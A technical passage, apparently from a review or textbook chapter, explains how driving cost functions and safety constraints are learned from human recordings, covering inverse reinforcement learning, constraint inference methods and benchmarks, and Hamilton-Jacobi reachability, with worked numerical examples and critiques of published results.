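Suppose the close pass saves two seconds in every recording. Let *a* be the cost of each second of delay and *b* the cost of being close to the cyclist. The recordings show only that 2*a* − *b* = 1.39. One solution is *a* = 0.69 and *b* = 0, which describes drivers who don't mind being close. Another is *a* = 2 and *b* = 2.61, which describes drivers who strongly dislike being close but are in a hurry. Both fit the data perfectly. On a road where the close pass saves only half a second, the first solution predicts that 59% of drivers will pass closely,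 and the second predicts 17%.

A penalty on large weights is a convenient way to pick one of the solutions, but the choice isn't based on evidence. The usual squared penalty, when very weak, gives *a* = 0.55 and *b* = −0.28, which rewards the planner for driving close to the cyclist. Engineers can prevent this by requiring *b* to be at least zero, but to estimate *b* properly they need recordings in which the time saved varies.

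The weight on an event is harder to learn when the event never occurs in the recordings. For example, a feature might equal 1 if a trajectory ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Its average in the recordings is zero, so the maximum-entropy gradient for its weight is the collision rate that the model predicts. If any candidate trajectory includes a collision, that rate is above zero, and the weight keeps growing until training ends or the penalty on large weights stops it. The final value depends on when training ends and how strong the penalty is, not on how bad a collision is. If no candidate includes a collision, the gradient is zero and the recordings have no effect on the weight.

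More recordings help only a little. Suppose that in each of 1,000 collision-free recordings, the driver could have chosen one other trajectory, equally good except that it ended in a crash. With a collision weight of 10, the chance of no crashes in the whole set is about 96%. With a weight of 20, it is almost 100%. Engineers can use the data to rule out very low weights but can hardly distinguish 10 from 20, although a weight of 20 penalises a collision twice as heavily relative to delay. They can also use constraint inference, which treats the absence of an event as evidence that it is forbidden.

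### A driver model that crashed in the scenes it learned from

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a driver model with a cost function learned from real driving. An automated vehicle uses the model to predict how a person nearby will respond to it. They copied the model from a published vehicle controller. Its cost function had four features: deviation from the driver's preferred speed, position in the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, and closeness to other vehicles.

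The researchers tried to fit a separate set of weights to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them. In 97% of the failures, the algorithm seemed to be moving toward weights that rewarded deviation from the preferred speed, much as the cyclist example can produce a reward for closeness.

That left 3,279 fitted models. Siebinga and colleagues put each one at the start of the scene it had learned from and gave it perfect knowledge of how the other vehicles would move. All the human drivers had changed lane safely. The models did this:

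| Outcome | Share of the 3,279 models |
|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% |
| Stayed behind another vehicle | 18.1% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Collisions and road departures together make up 41.7%. Even the models that did change lane left a shorter time gap to the vehicle ahead than the human drivers had, averaging 0.85 seconds at the moment of the lane change compared with 1.05.

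Many of the collisions had the same cause. The model assigns a high cost to the area around every other vehicle, and the size and shape of that area are fixed. When a human moves safely into a gap in the left lane, they enter the high-cost area around a vehicle there, and the algorithm can only fit this manoeuvre by giving closeness a low weight. Moving left still has a cost, so the model stays in its lane and runs into the slower vehicle ahead, because the low weight also gives that collision a low cost.

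The 41.7% crash rate applies only to the models tested, not to inverse reinforcement learning in general, and even less to automated vehicles. Each model learned from a single lane change and planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, or 6 metres at the average speed of 30 metres per second. A planner with such a short horizon would have difficulty avoiding a slower vehicle whatever its weights. Siebinga and colleagues argue that more recordings would help only slightly because the features are at fault, but they did not test this or a longer horizon. They also did not connect the model to a vehicle controller, which might have compensated for some of the bad predictions.

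The study shows that weights can fit safe human driving and still produce crashes in the same scenes. A score based on distance from the human trajectory could miss these crashes, because a sideswipe may involve only a small sideways error. Engineers therefore need to run a planner with the learned cost function in simulation and count the crashes, starting with the training scenes.

### Learning a cost for every place and moment

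A handful of hand-made features can't describe a busy city street. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, instead trained a neural network to produce the costs from laser scans and a detailed map. For each future moment, the network outputs a grid of the area around the car, seen from above, with a cost in every cell. The stack of grids is called a cost volume. To score a trajectory, the planner adds up the costs of the cells it passes through at the corresponding moments:

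*C*(τ) = Σ over *t* of *c*ₜ(position of τ at time *t*)

The planner samples curves and speeds that the car can physically follow and picks the combination with the lowest cost. The network learns the cost of each grid cell without labelled costs, through a maximum-margin objective that compares the human's trajectory with the alternatives. This signal is sparse because one trajectory touches only a small part of the grid. The team therefore also trained the network to detect other vehicles and forecast their movements.

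It can be hard to tell why a cell in such a grid has a high cost. *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) builds the cost from parts that engineers can inspect. Its network predicts where the road is, which lanes the car may use, and how likely other road users are to occupy each place in the next few seconds. A scoring function with learned weights combines these predictions. *QuAD* (2024) trains the occupancy predictions first and the cost weights afterwards. Its margin depends on a candidate's distance from the human trajectory and on whether the candidate would hit anything.

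In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) no longer use a grid of costs, which they argue wastes training on places the car can't reach. Their planner generates 512 trajectories that the car could drive, in 16 groups of similar manoeuvres. A network gives each trajectory a cost between 0 and 100 at each moment, for each of six possible futures of the surrounding traffic. For the first second the planner uses the highest of the six costs, and after that an average weighted by how likely each future is. Within each group it blends the controls of the trajectories, giving more weight to those with lower costs, and it chooses the group with the lowest cost.

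The training objective is a descendant of maximum-margin planning. For each candidate *i*, it asks for

*C*ᵢ ≥ *C*(*h*) + *m*ᵢ

The margin *m*ᵢ grows with the candidate's distance from the human trajectory and jumps if the candidate collides or leaves the road. The jump for collisions adds information that the drivers' choices lack, since the recordings contain no crashes. The recordings do show where other road users were, so software can work out which candidates would be likely to hit someone, and training can assign those a high cost.

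On nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, the planner's average distance from the human trajectory was 0.71 metres, and 0.07% of its plans collided. ST-P3, an earlier planner that uses a grid of costs, scored 2.11 metres and 0.71%. The gain over planners that predict a trajectory directly was much smaller. For example, the small version of SparseDrive had a collision rate of 0.08% and stayed closer to the human trajectory, at 0.61 metres.

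The team also tested the planner on 2.58 hours of driving in Germany without further training. Its collision rate was 0.68%, compared with 2.73% for SparseDrive and 0.87% for Alpamayo 1.5, a model more than a hundred times larger. Alpamayo's trajectories were closer to those of the human drivers (1.48 metres away, compared with 2.31 for the planner), but it collided more often, so closeness to the human trajectory was a poor guide to safety in this test.

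Abouelazm and colleagues also trained versions with different margins, which shows where the improvement came from. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe candidate has a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What sets the margin | Collisions, nuScenes | Collisions, Germany | Ranking score, nuScenes | Ranking score, Germany |
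|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.11% | 1.48% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.07% | 0.68% | 0.86 | 0.63 |

With imitation alone, the planner collided more than twice as often as with both kinds of margin. But the safety terms also worked better with the human trajectory than without it. The ranking scores for Germany were only 0.63, so the learned costs often fail to separate safe candidates from unsafe ones on unfamiliar roads, even though the final plans rarely collide.

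All these tests were open-loop. The collision margin also does little to protect the cyclist. A close pass that hits nobody in any predicted future gets no extra margin, so the planner will still learn to prefer it if most drivers do.

Engineers can correct such a preference after training, because the costs have a fixed maximum. If an outside source gives a trajectory a penalty *E* between 0 and 1, the planner replaces its cost *C* with (1 − *E*)*C* + 100*E*. Abouelazm and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that transmits its state by radio. The penalty gives every trajectory through a red light a high cost, so the planner chooses one that stops. A minimum distance for passing cyclists could work the same way, but engineers would have to choose the distance themselves.

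### Building perceived risk into the cost

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, start from a theory of what drivers respond to. Their "driver's risk field" covers the road ahead and represents how likely the driver thinks the car is to end up in each place over the next few seconds. The field is strongest near the car and follows its predicted path. It gets longer at higher speeds and wider when the driver steers more sharply, because people control a car less precisely in a turn. Perceived risk is

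Σ over all places of (believed probability of being there × cost of what is there)

The model assigns a high cost to a tree or a parked car and none to open road. It tries to drive at a preferred speed and slows down or steers away only when the perceived risk exceeds a threshold, rather than always minimising that risk. This matches how people drift within their lane instead of holding its exact centre.

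The researchers set the model's parameters using simulator data from one 25-year-old volunteer, who completed ten runs driving normally and ten driving faster. They then compared the model with published studies of human drivers in seven kinds of situation. The model slowed down in sharp curves and on narrow roads, moved away from parked cars and oncoming traffic, and kept a nearly constant time headway. One set of rules reproduced behaviour that usually needs several models. However, the researchers compared general trends rather than individual trajectories, and data from one volunteer provide little evidence of how much drivers vary.

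The model accounts only for visible hazards. After overtaking, it doesn't fully return to its own lane, because it treats an empty oncoming lane as harmless. At a junction it would speed up, because there is more open road. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding artificial costs in such places, but this would bring back some of the hand-written rules that the theory was meant to replace.

Unlike a cost learned only from drivers' choices, the risk field separates the probability of a collision from its consequences, so engineers can assign a high cost to hitting a cyclist even if drivers behave as though it were low. But the probability is still the driver's belief, not a measured crash rate, and overconfident drivers will have a field that is too narrow. The inferred costs also remain ambiguous, because doubling both the cost of every object and the threshold doesn't change when the model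 reacts.

Researchers have mostly used the idea to imitate other road users. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* gives each of two merging drivers a risk threshold, and changing the threshold makes a driver more aggressive or more cautious. *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* (Du, 2022) uses the field to create difficult simulated traffic for testing planners. Such simulations need a human tolerance for risk, but a planner that adopts this tolerance will take the same risks as the drivers it came from.

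## Learning constraints from what drivers never do

Recordings without crashes provide little evidence of how heavily a cost function should penalise a crash, but the absence of an event can still be evidence of a rule. If pulling into a 4-metre gap would save drivers time and none of them ever does it, something is probably stopping them. Constraint inference therefore searches for states or actions that would have served the drivers' goals but that no driver chose, and forbids them.

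To infer constraints from what drivers avoid, engineers first have to know the drivers' goals. When a driver avoids something, the recording is equally consistent with a rule against it and a high cost for it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, therefore fix the cost function in advance and attribute whatever it can't explain to constraints. Most later methods do the same. The cost function is usually simple, such as one that penalises long travel times and jerky motion, and anything it leaves out can be mistaken for a constraint. If it includes only travel time, drivers who brake gently for comfort will seem to be obeying a rule against hard braking.

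### How much a constraint improves the explanation

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They start from the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory becomes exponentially less likely as its cost *C* rises. They then add a set *F* of forbidden states or actions:

*P*(τ | *F*) = exp(−*C*(τ)) / *Z*(*F*) if τ avoids *F*, and 0 otherwise

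*Z*(*F*) is the sum of exp(−*C*) over the trajectories that remain. Suppose that *F* removes trajectories to which the unconstrained model gave a total probability of *m*. The remaining ones share the freed probability, so each becomes 1/(1 − *m*) times as likely. If *N* independent recordings all avoid *F*, their joint likelihood rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *m*))^*N*

The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any recording.

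Suppose a model without constraints puts 20% of its probability on gaps of less than 5 metres, because short gaps save time, but none of 50 recordings contains such a gap. Forbidding these gaps multiplies the likelihood of the recordings by (1/0.8)^50, or about 70,000. If drivers were free to choose such gaps, as the model assumes, the chance that all 50 would avoid them would be about one in 70,000.

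The same model gives a swerve onto the hard shoulder a probability of 0.1% per recording. The 50 recordings contain no swerve either, but forbidding it raises the likelihood of the data by a factor of only 1.05, because even without a rule there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 drivers would swerve. The data can't show whether the manoeuvre is forbidden or whether nobody needed it. Engineers would need about 11,000 recordings without a swerve to get evidence as strong as they have for the gaps.

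Scobee and Sastry met the same problem in a test on a grid of 81 squares. Simulated travellers had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the hidden rules included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found several of the other rules but missed that one, because travellers heading for the bottom right would rarely make that move anyway.

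The opposite mistake is to forbid too much. If the algorithm may forbid any combination of states and actions, the highest likelihood always comes from forbidding everything that the recordings don't contain. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature:

1. Compute the share of trajectories in which the current model expects each state, action or feature to appear.
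2. Among those that appear in no recording, forbid the one with the largest share.
3. Update the model and compare its trajectories with the recordings. Stop when the latest constraint improves the match by less than a chosen threshold.

The constraints chosen by this shortcut remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. The threshold matters more in practice, because with a low threshold and few recordings, many of the constraints are false. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle, the algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor but also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

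### One tailgater is enough

The formula gives a probability of zero to any recording that breaks the constraint. If one of the 50 drivers leaves a gap of 4 metres, the likelihood of the whole set under a 5-metre rule is zero, and the algorithm has to reject the rule, no matter how well it fits the other 49.

A hard constraint on gaps can therefore be no stricter than the closest follower in the data, and adding more drivers can only loosen it. Because highD contains so many close followers, no method of this kind could recover the German legal threshold of 0.9 seconds from that dataset. Measurement errors also loosen constraints. Just one of the false collisions in the raw NGSIM tracks would stop the algorithm from inferring that drivers must not collide.

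Engineers can first delete the recordings that break a rule, but only if they already know the rule. Some short gaps also aren't the driver's choice, since another car may have cut in. Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when each action has just one possible outcome. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend it to uncertain outcomes and estimate the demonstrators' risk tolerance along with the constraints.

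### Treating cheaper trajectories as unsafe

Chou and colleagues infer constraints without using probabilities. They assume that each demonstrator's trajectory was optimal or nearly optimal among those permitted. Any trajectory that scores better on the same objective and obeys the known limits, such as the vehicle's physics and the required start and end points, must then break an unknown one. Although the recordings contain only safe driving, each one yields a set of presumed unsafe examples.

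To generate these examples, the method starts from a trajectory that is cheaper than the demonstration, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it is still cheaper and physically possible, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and marks each cell 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe, subject to two conditions:

- every cell that a demonstration passes through is 0;
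- every cheaper trajectory passes through at least one cell marked 1.

The method uses an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation over whole numbers, to search for markings that satisfy both. To test whether a cell is certainly unsafe, it marks the cell safe and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

The presumed unsafe examples add a great deal of information. A grid of 25 cells has about 33.6 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations alone narrowed these to 256, and adding the more efficient trajectories, which were presumed unsafe, narrowed them to three. No further demonstration could have distinguished between those three, because no task on that grid had a more efficient route through just one of the doubtful cells.

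Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can learn for certain. A trajectory that scores better than the driver's shows that something along it is unsafe, but not where. The method can identify a particular state as unsafe only if all the other states on the trajectory are known to be safe. The car must therefore enter the unsafe state from a safe one and return to a safe one, each in a single time step. So the method can establish only an outer shell of the unsafe region, no thicker than the distance the car covers in one step. At 30 metres per second, with a position recorded every tenth of a second, that is 3 metres. The rest of the region is a guess based on assumptions about its shape, such as that unsafe cells tend to lie next to each other. That assumption is sensible for a parked van but less so for driving habits.

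The assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal is also hard to meet. A driver who waits six seconds behind a van when two would have been enough may have been looking at a phone, but the method, taken literally, would classify leaving after two seconds as unsafe. Chou and colleagues allowed for this in a test where people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. If a person's trajectory had cost *c*, the researchers treated any trajectory with a cost below 0.9*c* as certainly unsafe. Between 0.9*c* and *c*, the presumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. This test produced the largest errors of all their experiments.

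### *How To Not Drive*, step by step

Both methods divide the world into a manageable number of fixed cells, so neither suits real traffic without modification. On a motorway, the surrounding vehicles move and the same situation never occurs twice. Rezaee and Yadmellat adapted constraint inference to these conditions. They keep a simple cost function, which engineers can adjust without retraining, and learn only the constraint.

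The researchers first need a measure of how much a situation resembles the recordings. They represent each situation as a set of images covering an area 16 metres wide and 64 metres long, centred on the car. The images show the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, the lane markings, and where the car is about to go. The researchers use these images to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates a situation unlike the recordings. When the researchers created an artificial image with the car much too close to another vehicle, the network's reconstruction left the other vehicle out.

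Then they train a second network, the classifier, to decide what is forbidden:

1. For each recording, the planner generates its 91 candidate trajectories, discards those that the classifier currently forbids, and picks the cheapest of the rest. The cost function favours smooth motion, a speed near the limit and a position near the middle of the original lane after five seconds.
2. Every point on the human driver's trajectory gets the label "allowed".
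3. Each point on the planner's trajectory gets the label "forbidden" if the first network rates it as too unlike the recordings. Otherwise it gets no label.
4. The classifier learns from the new labels, and the process repeats.

The cost function matters because a trajectory gets the label "forbidden" only if the planner chose it for its low cost. At first the planner might drive straight into the car ahead to stay near the speed limit. No recorded driver does that, so the classifier learns to forbid it, and the planner switches to the lowest-cost trajectory that is still allowed. Over many rounds, the planner's choices become more like those of the recorded drivers.

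The planner was tested on NGSIM motorway traffic, with these results:

| Outcome | Share of test cases |
|---|---|
| Collision | 0.5% |
| Left the road | 0.3% |
| No permitted trajectory | 1.6% |

Each test consisted of a single plan in log replay, so the other vehicles didn't react to the car. Rezaee and Yadmellat argue that this matters less once training is complete, because the planner's trajectory should then be close to the human one. But they avoided closed-loop tests because the other vehicles wouldn't react. They give no figures for the same planner without the learned constraint, or with a simple minimum gap, so it is unclear how many collisions the constraint prevented. They say the constraint was rather aggressive, and that this contributed both to the low collision rate and to the cases with no permitted trajectory.

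The labelling rule also can't distinguish a dangerous manoeuvre from an unusual one, because it depends only on whether the planner would choose a trajectory and whether the recordings contain anything like it. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Rezaee co-wrote, changed this rule. A candidate trajectory is labelled bad if it leads to a collision, goes off the mapped road or leaves the car stuck. The candidate nearest to the human trajectory is labelled good, and the rest get no label. The car counts as stuck only if it has already stood still for a set time and could safely have moved, so waiting at a red light doesn't count.

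The planner multiplies each candidate's usual imitation score by a learned constraint value between 0 and 1. In closed-loop tests on inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions, training with the collision labels cut the share of runs with a collision from 29.6% to 22.9%. With all three kinds of label the share was 24.6%, but the car reached its destination without a collision in 69.2% of runs, compared with 60.3% for the version without constraints. These collision rates are still far too high for a real vehicle. The planner also no longer learns what is dangerous from what drivers avoid, because engineers wrote the three definitions themselves.

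### A benchmark with known answers

A constraint learned from people is hard to check because nobody knows which constraints the people were following. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by choosing the constraints themselves. They divided highD into 3,041 motorway scenes and added a simulated car, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. They set two limits, a speed of at most 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and a distance of at least 20 metres from other vehicles. They then trained software drivers using these limits, kept only the runs that obeyed them, and used those runs as demonstrations for four inference methods.

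Liu and colleagues chose their speed and distance limits because they worked in the simulator, so neither is a finding about safe driving. They tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but in many scenes the car already started above them. They also tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres. At highD's average speed of about 30 metres per second, 60 metres matches the common advice to keep two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, but the software drivers kept leaving the road to maintain it. The 20 metres the researchers settled on is a headway of 0.67 seconds at that speed, which is short enough for a fine in Germany.

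Each method inferred a constraint and learned to drive under it. The table gives the share of test runs in which the resulting driver broke the true limit.

| Method | Speed limit broken | Distance limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation, with penalties for unfamiliar behaviour | 14% | 19% |
| Classifier that separates demonstrations from other driving | 33% | 33% |
| Maximum entropy, based on Scobee and Sastry's approach | 31% | 41% |
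| Probability distribution over possible constraints | 24% | 31% |

None of the demonstrations broke the limits, yet every method produced a driver that broke them in at least one run in seven. The driver trained by adversarial imitation left the road much more often than the others and collected by far the lowest reward, even though the method looks best in the table. The violation rates also combine errors in inferring the limits with errors in control, because a driver that hasn't learned to control the car well can break a limit that the method inferred correctly.

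Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler test on small grids, where they could inspect the learned constraints directly. In most cases, the methods learned constraints that ruled out more than the true rules did, even when the behaviour closely matched the demonstrations. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that a constraint is correct, because a planner that never needs to enter a square will behave the same whether or not that square is forbidden.

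The researchers also tested the methods in simulated robot tasks, using sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% contained a violation. The more violations there were, the more often the learned behaviour broke the limit. The maximum-entropy method was least affected, but it too got much worse at 80%. It can tolerate some violations because, unlike Scobee and Sastry's original, it uses a neural network that rates actions between 0 and 1 instead of forbidding them outright. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced this version, which also works without dividing the world into cells.

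### Constraints that hold on average

A more direct way to deal with the tailgater is to require the constraint to hold only on average. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) calls this a soft constraint. Some planners use the term differently, for a constraint that can be violated in return for a penalty. The paper's method learns a function *c* that assigns a value to each state-action pair. The total of *c* along a trajectory, averaged over all trajectories, must not exceed a fixed limit β, though individual trajectories may exceed it.

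Suppose one of the 50 recordings in the earlier example does contain a gap of less than 5 metres. That recording rules out a complete ban. But a rule that caps such gaps at 2% of trajectories, where the unconstrained model expects 20%, multiplies the likelihood of the recordings by (0.98/0.8)^49 × (0.02/0.2), or about 2,000, so the recordings still support a rule despite the one exception.

Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the best way of driving under the current constraint. The second raises *c* for the driving styles found so far, especially where they differ from the recordings, while keeping the average *c* for the human drivers within β. Repeating these steps forbids, one by one, the styles that earn more reward than the human drivers do. On highD, the learned constraint gave high values to fewer of the speeds and gaps that drivers had used than the constraints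 from two earlier methods did. This is a reasonable check that the constraint permits normal driving, but it doesn't test whether the constraint forbids the right things.

A constraint that holds only on average can also allow unsafe driving on individual trips. In highD, 12.6% of vehicles stayed too close for at least a second. A soft constraint fitted to that rate would let a planner do the same on about one trip in eight, and the planner could tailgate on the trips where doing so gains the most time. Regulators and passengers are unlikely to accept that keeping a long gap on some trips makes up for tailgating on others.

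Gaurav and colleagues note that the method also learns only one constraint at a time and needs to know the reward in advance. They expect that if the demonstrators drive badly, the method will learn constraints that make the bad driving look optimal. For example, it could learn from hesitant drivers a rule against entering safe gaps.

### Asking for a level of confidence

Whether 50 recordings are enough depends on how costly a mistake would be. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For a following distance, this means a minimum gap that is probably no shorter than the true minimum. (The driving example in the paper's impact statement has the inequality the wrong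 way round, which would make the learned gap the shorter of the two.)

The method estimates what fraction of people would judge a trajectory safe. It represents this fraction with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. Because the data are limited, it uses a cautious value from the lower end of the curve instead of the average. Suppose ten pieces of evidence suggest a trajectory is safe and none suggests otherwise. Starting from a flat curve, the average is 0.92, but the value that the true fraction exceeds with 90% confidence is 0.81. With 100 pieces of evidence, that value rises to 0.98, so the constraint starts out strict and relaxes as recordings accumulate.

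Engineers can use this to decide whether to collect more data or accept less confidence if the planner drives too timidly at the required confidence level. In simulated robot tasks, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward, while increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward at the same confidence. In Liu and colleagues' two highD tasks, the method broke the limits less often than earlier methods and earned more reward.

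However, Subramanian and colleagues assume that the demonstrators obey the true constraint. If most drivers follow too closely, more recordings will increase the method's statistical confidence that a short gap is acceptable. The 90% refers to uncertainty about the drivers' rule, and the calculation doesn't use crash rates.

### When "feasible" means typical

The DRIVE method of Geng and colleagues goes furthest in treating common behaviour as permitted behaviour. It gives each change from one state *s* to the next, *s*′, a score φ of zero or more:

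*p*(*s*′ | *s*) ∝ exp(−φ(*s*, *s*′))

A low φ means the change is common in human driving, and the planner may use only changes with φ of at most 0.05. Closing in on the car ahead the way drivers usually do gets a low φ, even if the gap is too short to stop in.

The engineers set the familiar limits by hand: a top speed of 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), an acceleration of at most 5 m/s² and a distance of at least 10 metres from the vehicle ahead. The learned score covers obstacles and driving habits that are harder to write down. Geng and colleagues trained it on recordings of one junction in inD and applied it to a roundabout and a motorway without retraining.

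On both the roundabout and the motorway, the method broke its learned constraint 0.00% of the time. The planner chose its trajectories using the same score, so this figure shows only that it stayed within what the score counts as normal. It broke the collision constraint 4.70% of the time on the roundabout and 4.58% on the motorway. That constraint is a minimum distance, so some of these violations may not have been crashes, but they show that a plan can score as typical and still bring the car too close to another vehicle.

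The published training formula also has a problem. The probabilities of all possible next states must add up to one, which requires a term that depends on φ, but the paper treats this term as a constant. Training then lowers φ for the recorded changes and never raises it for the others, so a score of zero for everything would be a perfect solution. Such a score would forbid nothing and would also produce a violation rate of 0.00%. The trained network may well have avoided this, since the paper's maps show forbidden areas gradually lining up with real obstacles, but the violation rate can't confirm it. A better test would measure how often the score rejects trajectories known to be dangerous.

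### How a bad constraint shows up in testing

The easiest failure to notice is that the planner has no permitted trajectory. At a rate of 1.6%, a planner that makes ten plans a second would fail this way about ten times a minute. These failures would probably cluster in dense or unusual traffic, where the car most needs a plan. Engineers should record what the planner does next, because if it brakes hard whenever it has no permitted trajectory, a constraint meant to prevent collisions may cause rear-end ones. Testers also need to report progress alongside the collision rate, since a low rate is less impressive if the car achieves it by staying still.

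It is harder to notice when a constraint forbids a rare but correct evasion. In ordinary recordings, nobody needs to swerve onto the verge, so a planner that can't do so scores the same as one that can. Testers have to build scenes in which swerving is the only way to avoid a crash and check whether the constraint allows it. Recorded near-crashes can help if researchers haven't removed the ones in which the driver steered.

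Testing against human data can't reveal when a constraint permits a common but dangerous habit. If 80% of drivers pass a cyclist closely, constraint inference won't forbid close passes, and the planner's close passes will match the recordings. To catch this, engineers need limits from outside the data, such as a legal headway or a minimum passing distance, and should count how often the learned constraint allows the planner to break them. For the swerve, they need to work out which actions would still avoid a collision from the car's current position, whether or not any recorded driver took them.

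## Working out from which states a collision can still be avoided

Engineers can calculate whether an emergency stop would still prevent a crash, because that depends on the vehicle, the road and the other road users, not on how often drivers brake that hard.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a stopped car blocks the lane 30 metres ahead, and there is no room to steer around it. Braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, the car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the state is feasible. If the driver waits half a second before braking, only 20 metres remain and a crash is certain, although the cars have not touched yet. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such a state "safe-yet-infeasible".

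### The worst moment under the best driving

To calculate feasibility, engineers first need a function *h* that scores each state by itself. It is positive if the state is a collision and zero or negative if it isn't. The feasibility value *V* of a state is the worst score that lies ahead if the vehicle drives as well as possible from there:

*V*(*s*) = min over ways of driving of (max over present and future moments of *h*)

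A state is feasible if *V*(*s*) ≤ 0.

In the example, *h* is the negative of the gap to the stopped car. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² immediately, the gap is 30 metres at the start, 14 after one second, 6 after two, and 5 when the car stops. The worst (highest) value of *h* is therefore −5, and no other way of driving improves on this, so *V* = −5. After a delay of half a second, *V* = +5, because even braking as hard as it can, the car needs five metres more than it has to stop.

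Engineers can't check every possible way of driving separately, but they can work backwards from the end with a recursion:

*V*(*s*) = max{ *h*(*s*), min over actions *a* of *V*(*s*′) }

Here *s*′ is the state that action *a* leads to. When the car is stopped 5 metres from the obstacle, the value is −5. Half a second earlier, the car is 6 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second. The score of that state is −6 and the best action leads to a state with a value of −5, so its value is the larger of the two, −5. Repeating this step carries the value back to the state 30 metres away.

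The recursion takes a maximum where an ordinary cost function takes a sum, so nothing can make up for a collision, not even a time saving large enough to do so in a sum.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Other road users also act, so the recursion needs an assumption about them. The most cautious one is that the other driver, whose action is *b*, always does whatever makes things worst:

*V*(*s*) = max{ *h*(*s*), min over *a* of max over *b* of *V*(*s*′) }

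Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the version of this calculation for continuous time. It solves the equation

∂*V*/∂*t* + max{ 0, min over *a* of max over *b* of ∇*V* · *f* } = 0

where *f* describes how the two vehicles move, so ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which the value changes as they do. The maximum with zero prevents a bad moment from being forgotten once it has passed. A computer divides the possible states into a grid, starts with *V* = *h* in every cell and works backwards through time. The result is a table of values, from which the planner can also read the best evasive action in each state.

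The method's main weakness is the size of the grid. Describing two cars takes about five numbers, which are their relative position in two directions, their relative heading and their two speeds. With 50 steps for each number, the grid has about 310 million cells. A third car adds four more numbers and makes the grid 6.25 million times larger. Engineers therefore usually consider the other vehicles one at a time, which can miss cases where the car could avoid either of two vehicles but not both.

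Engineers can do the slow calculation in advance. While driving, the planner in *DualShield* (2026) can look up values in a table computed offline for the worst-case responses of human drivers. The table describes positions relative to the planner's own car, so the planner can reuse it in different scenes.

Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, show that several well-known definitions of an unsafe state fit the same framework. They differ in what they assume the two vehicles will do:

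| Approach | What the vehicles may do | A state is unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Anything physically possible, and the other driver tries to cause a crash | The car can't avoid a crash however well it drives |
| Forward reachable sets | Anything physically possible | The areas the two could reach overlap |
| Safety Force Field | Only procedures that end in a stop | Some pair of these procedures leads to a crash |
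| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Only brake at fixed rates | They crash while braking |
| Constant motion | Keep their present speed and steering | They crash |

Engineers can use recordings of human driving to limit what this calculation assumes the other driver may do, or to learn the value itself from recorded changes of state.

### Learning what other drivers may reasonably do

In the worst-case game, a car alongside in the next lane is a threat because its driver could swerve at any moment. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, use recordings to exclude such behaviour. They assume that reasonable drivers never put themselves in a position where they can't avoid a collision. The recordings should then show how quickly a reasonable driver will approach another vehicle.

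They measure closeness with a function *B* that is zero on an ellipse around the other vehicle and grows with distance:

*B* = Δ*x*²/5.4² + Δ*y*²/2.4² − 1

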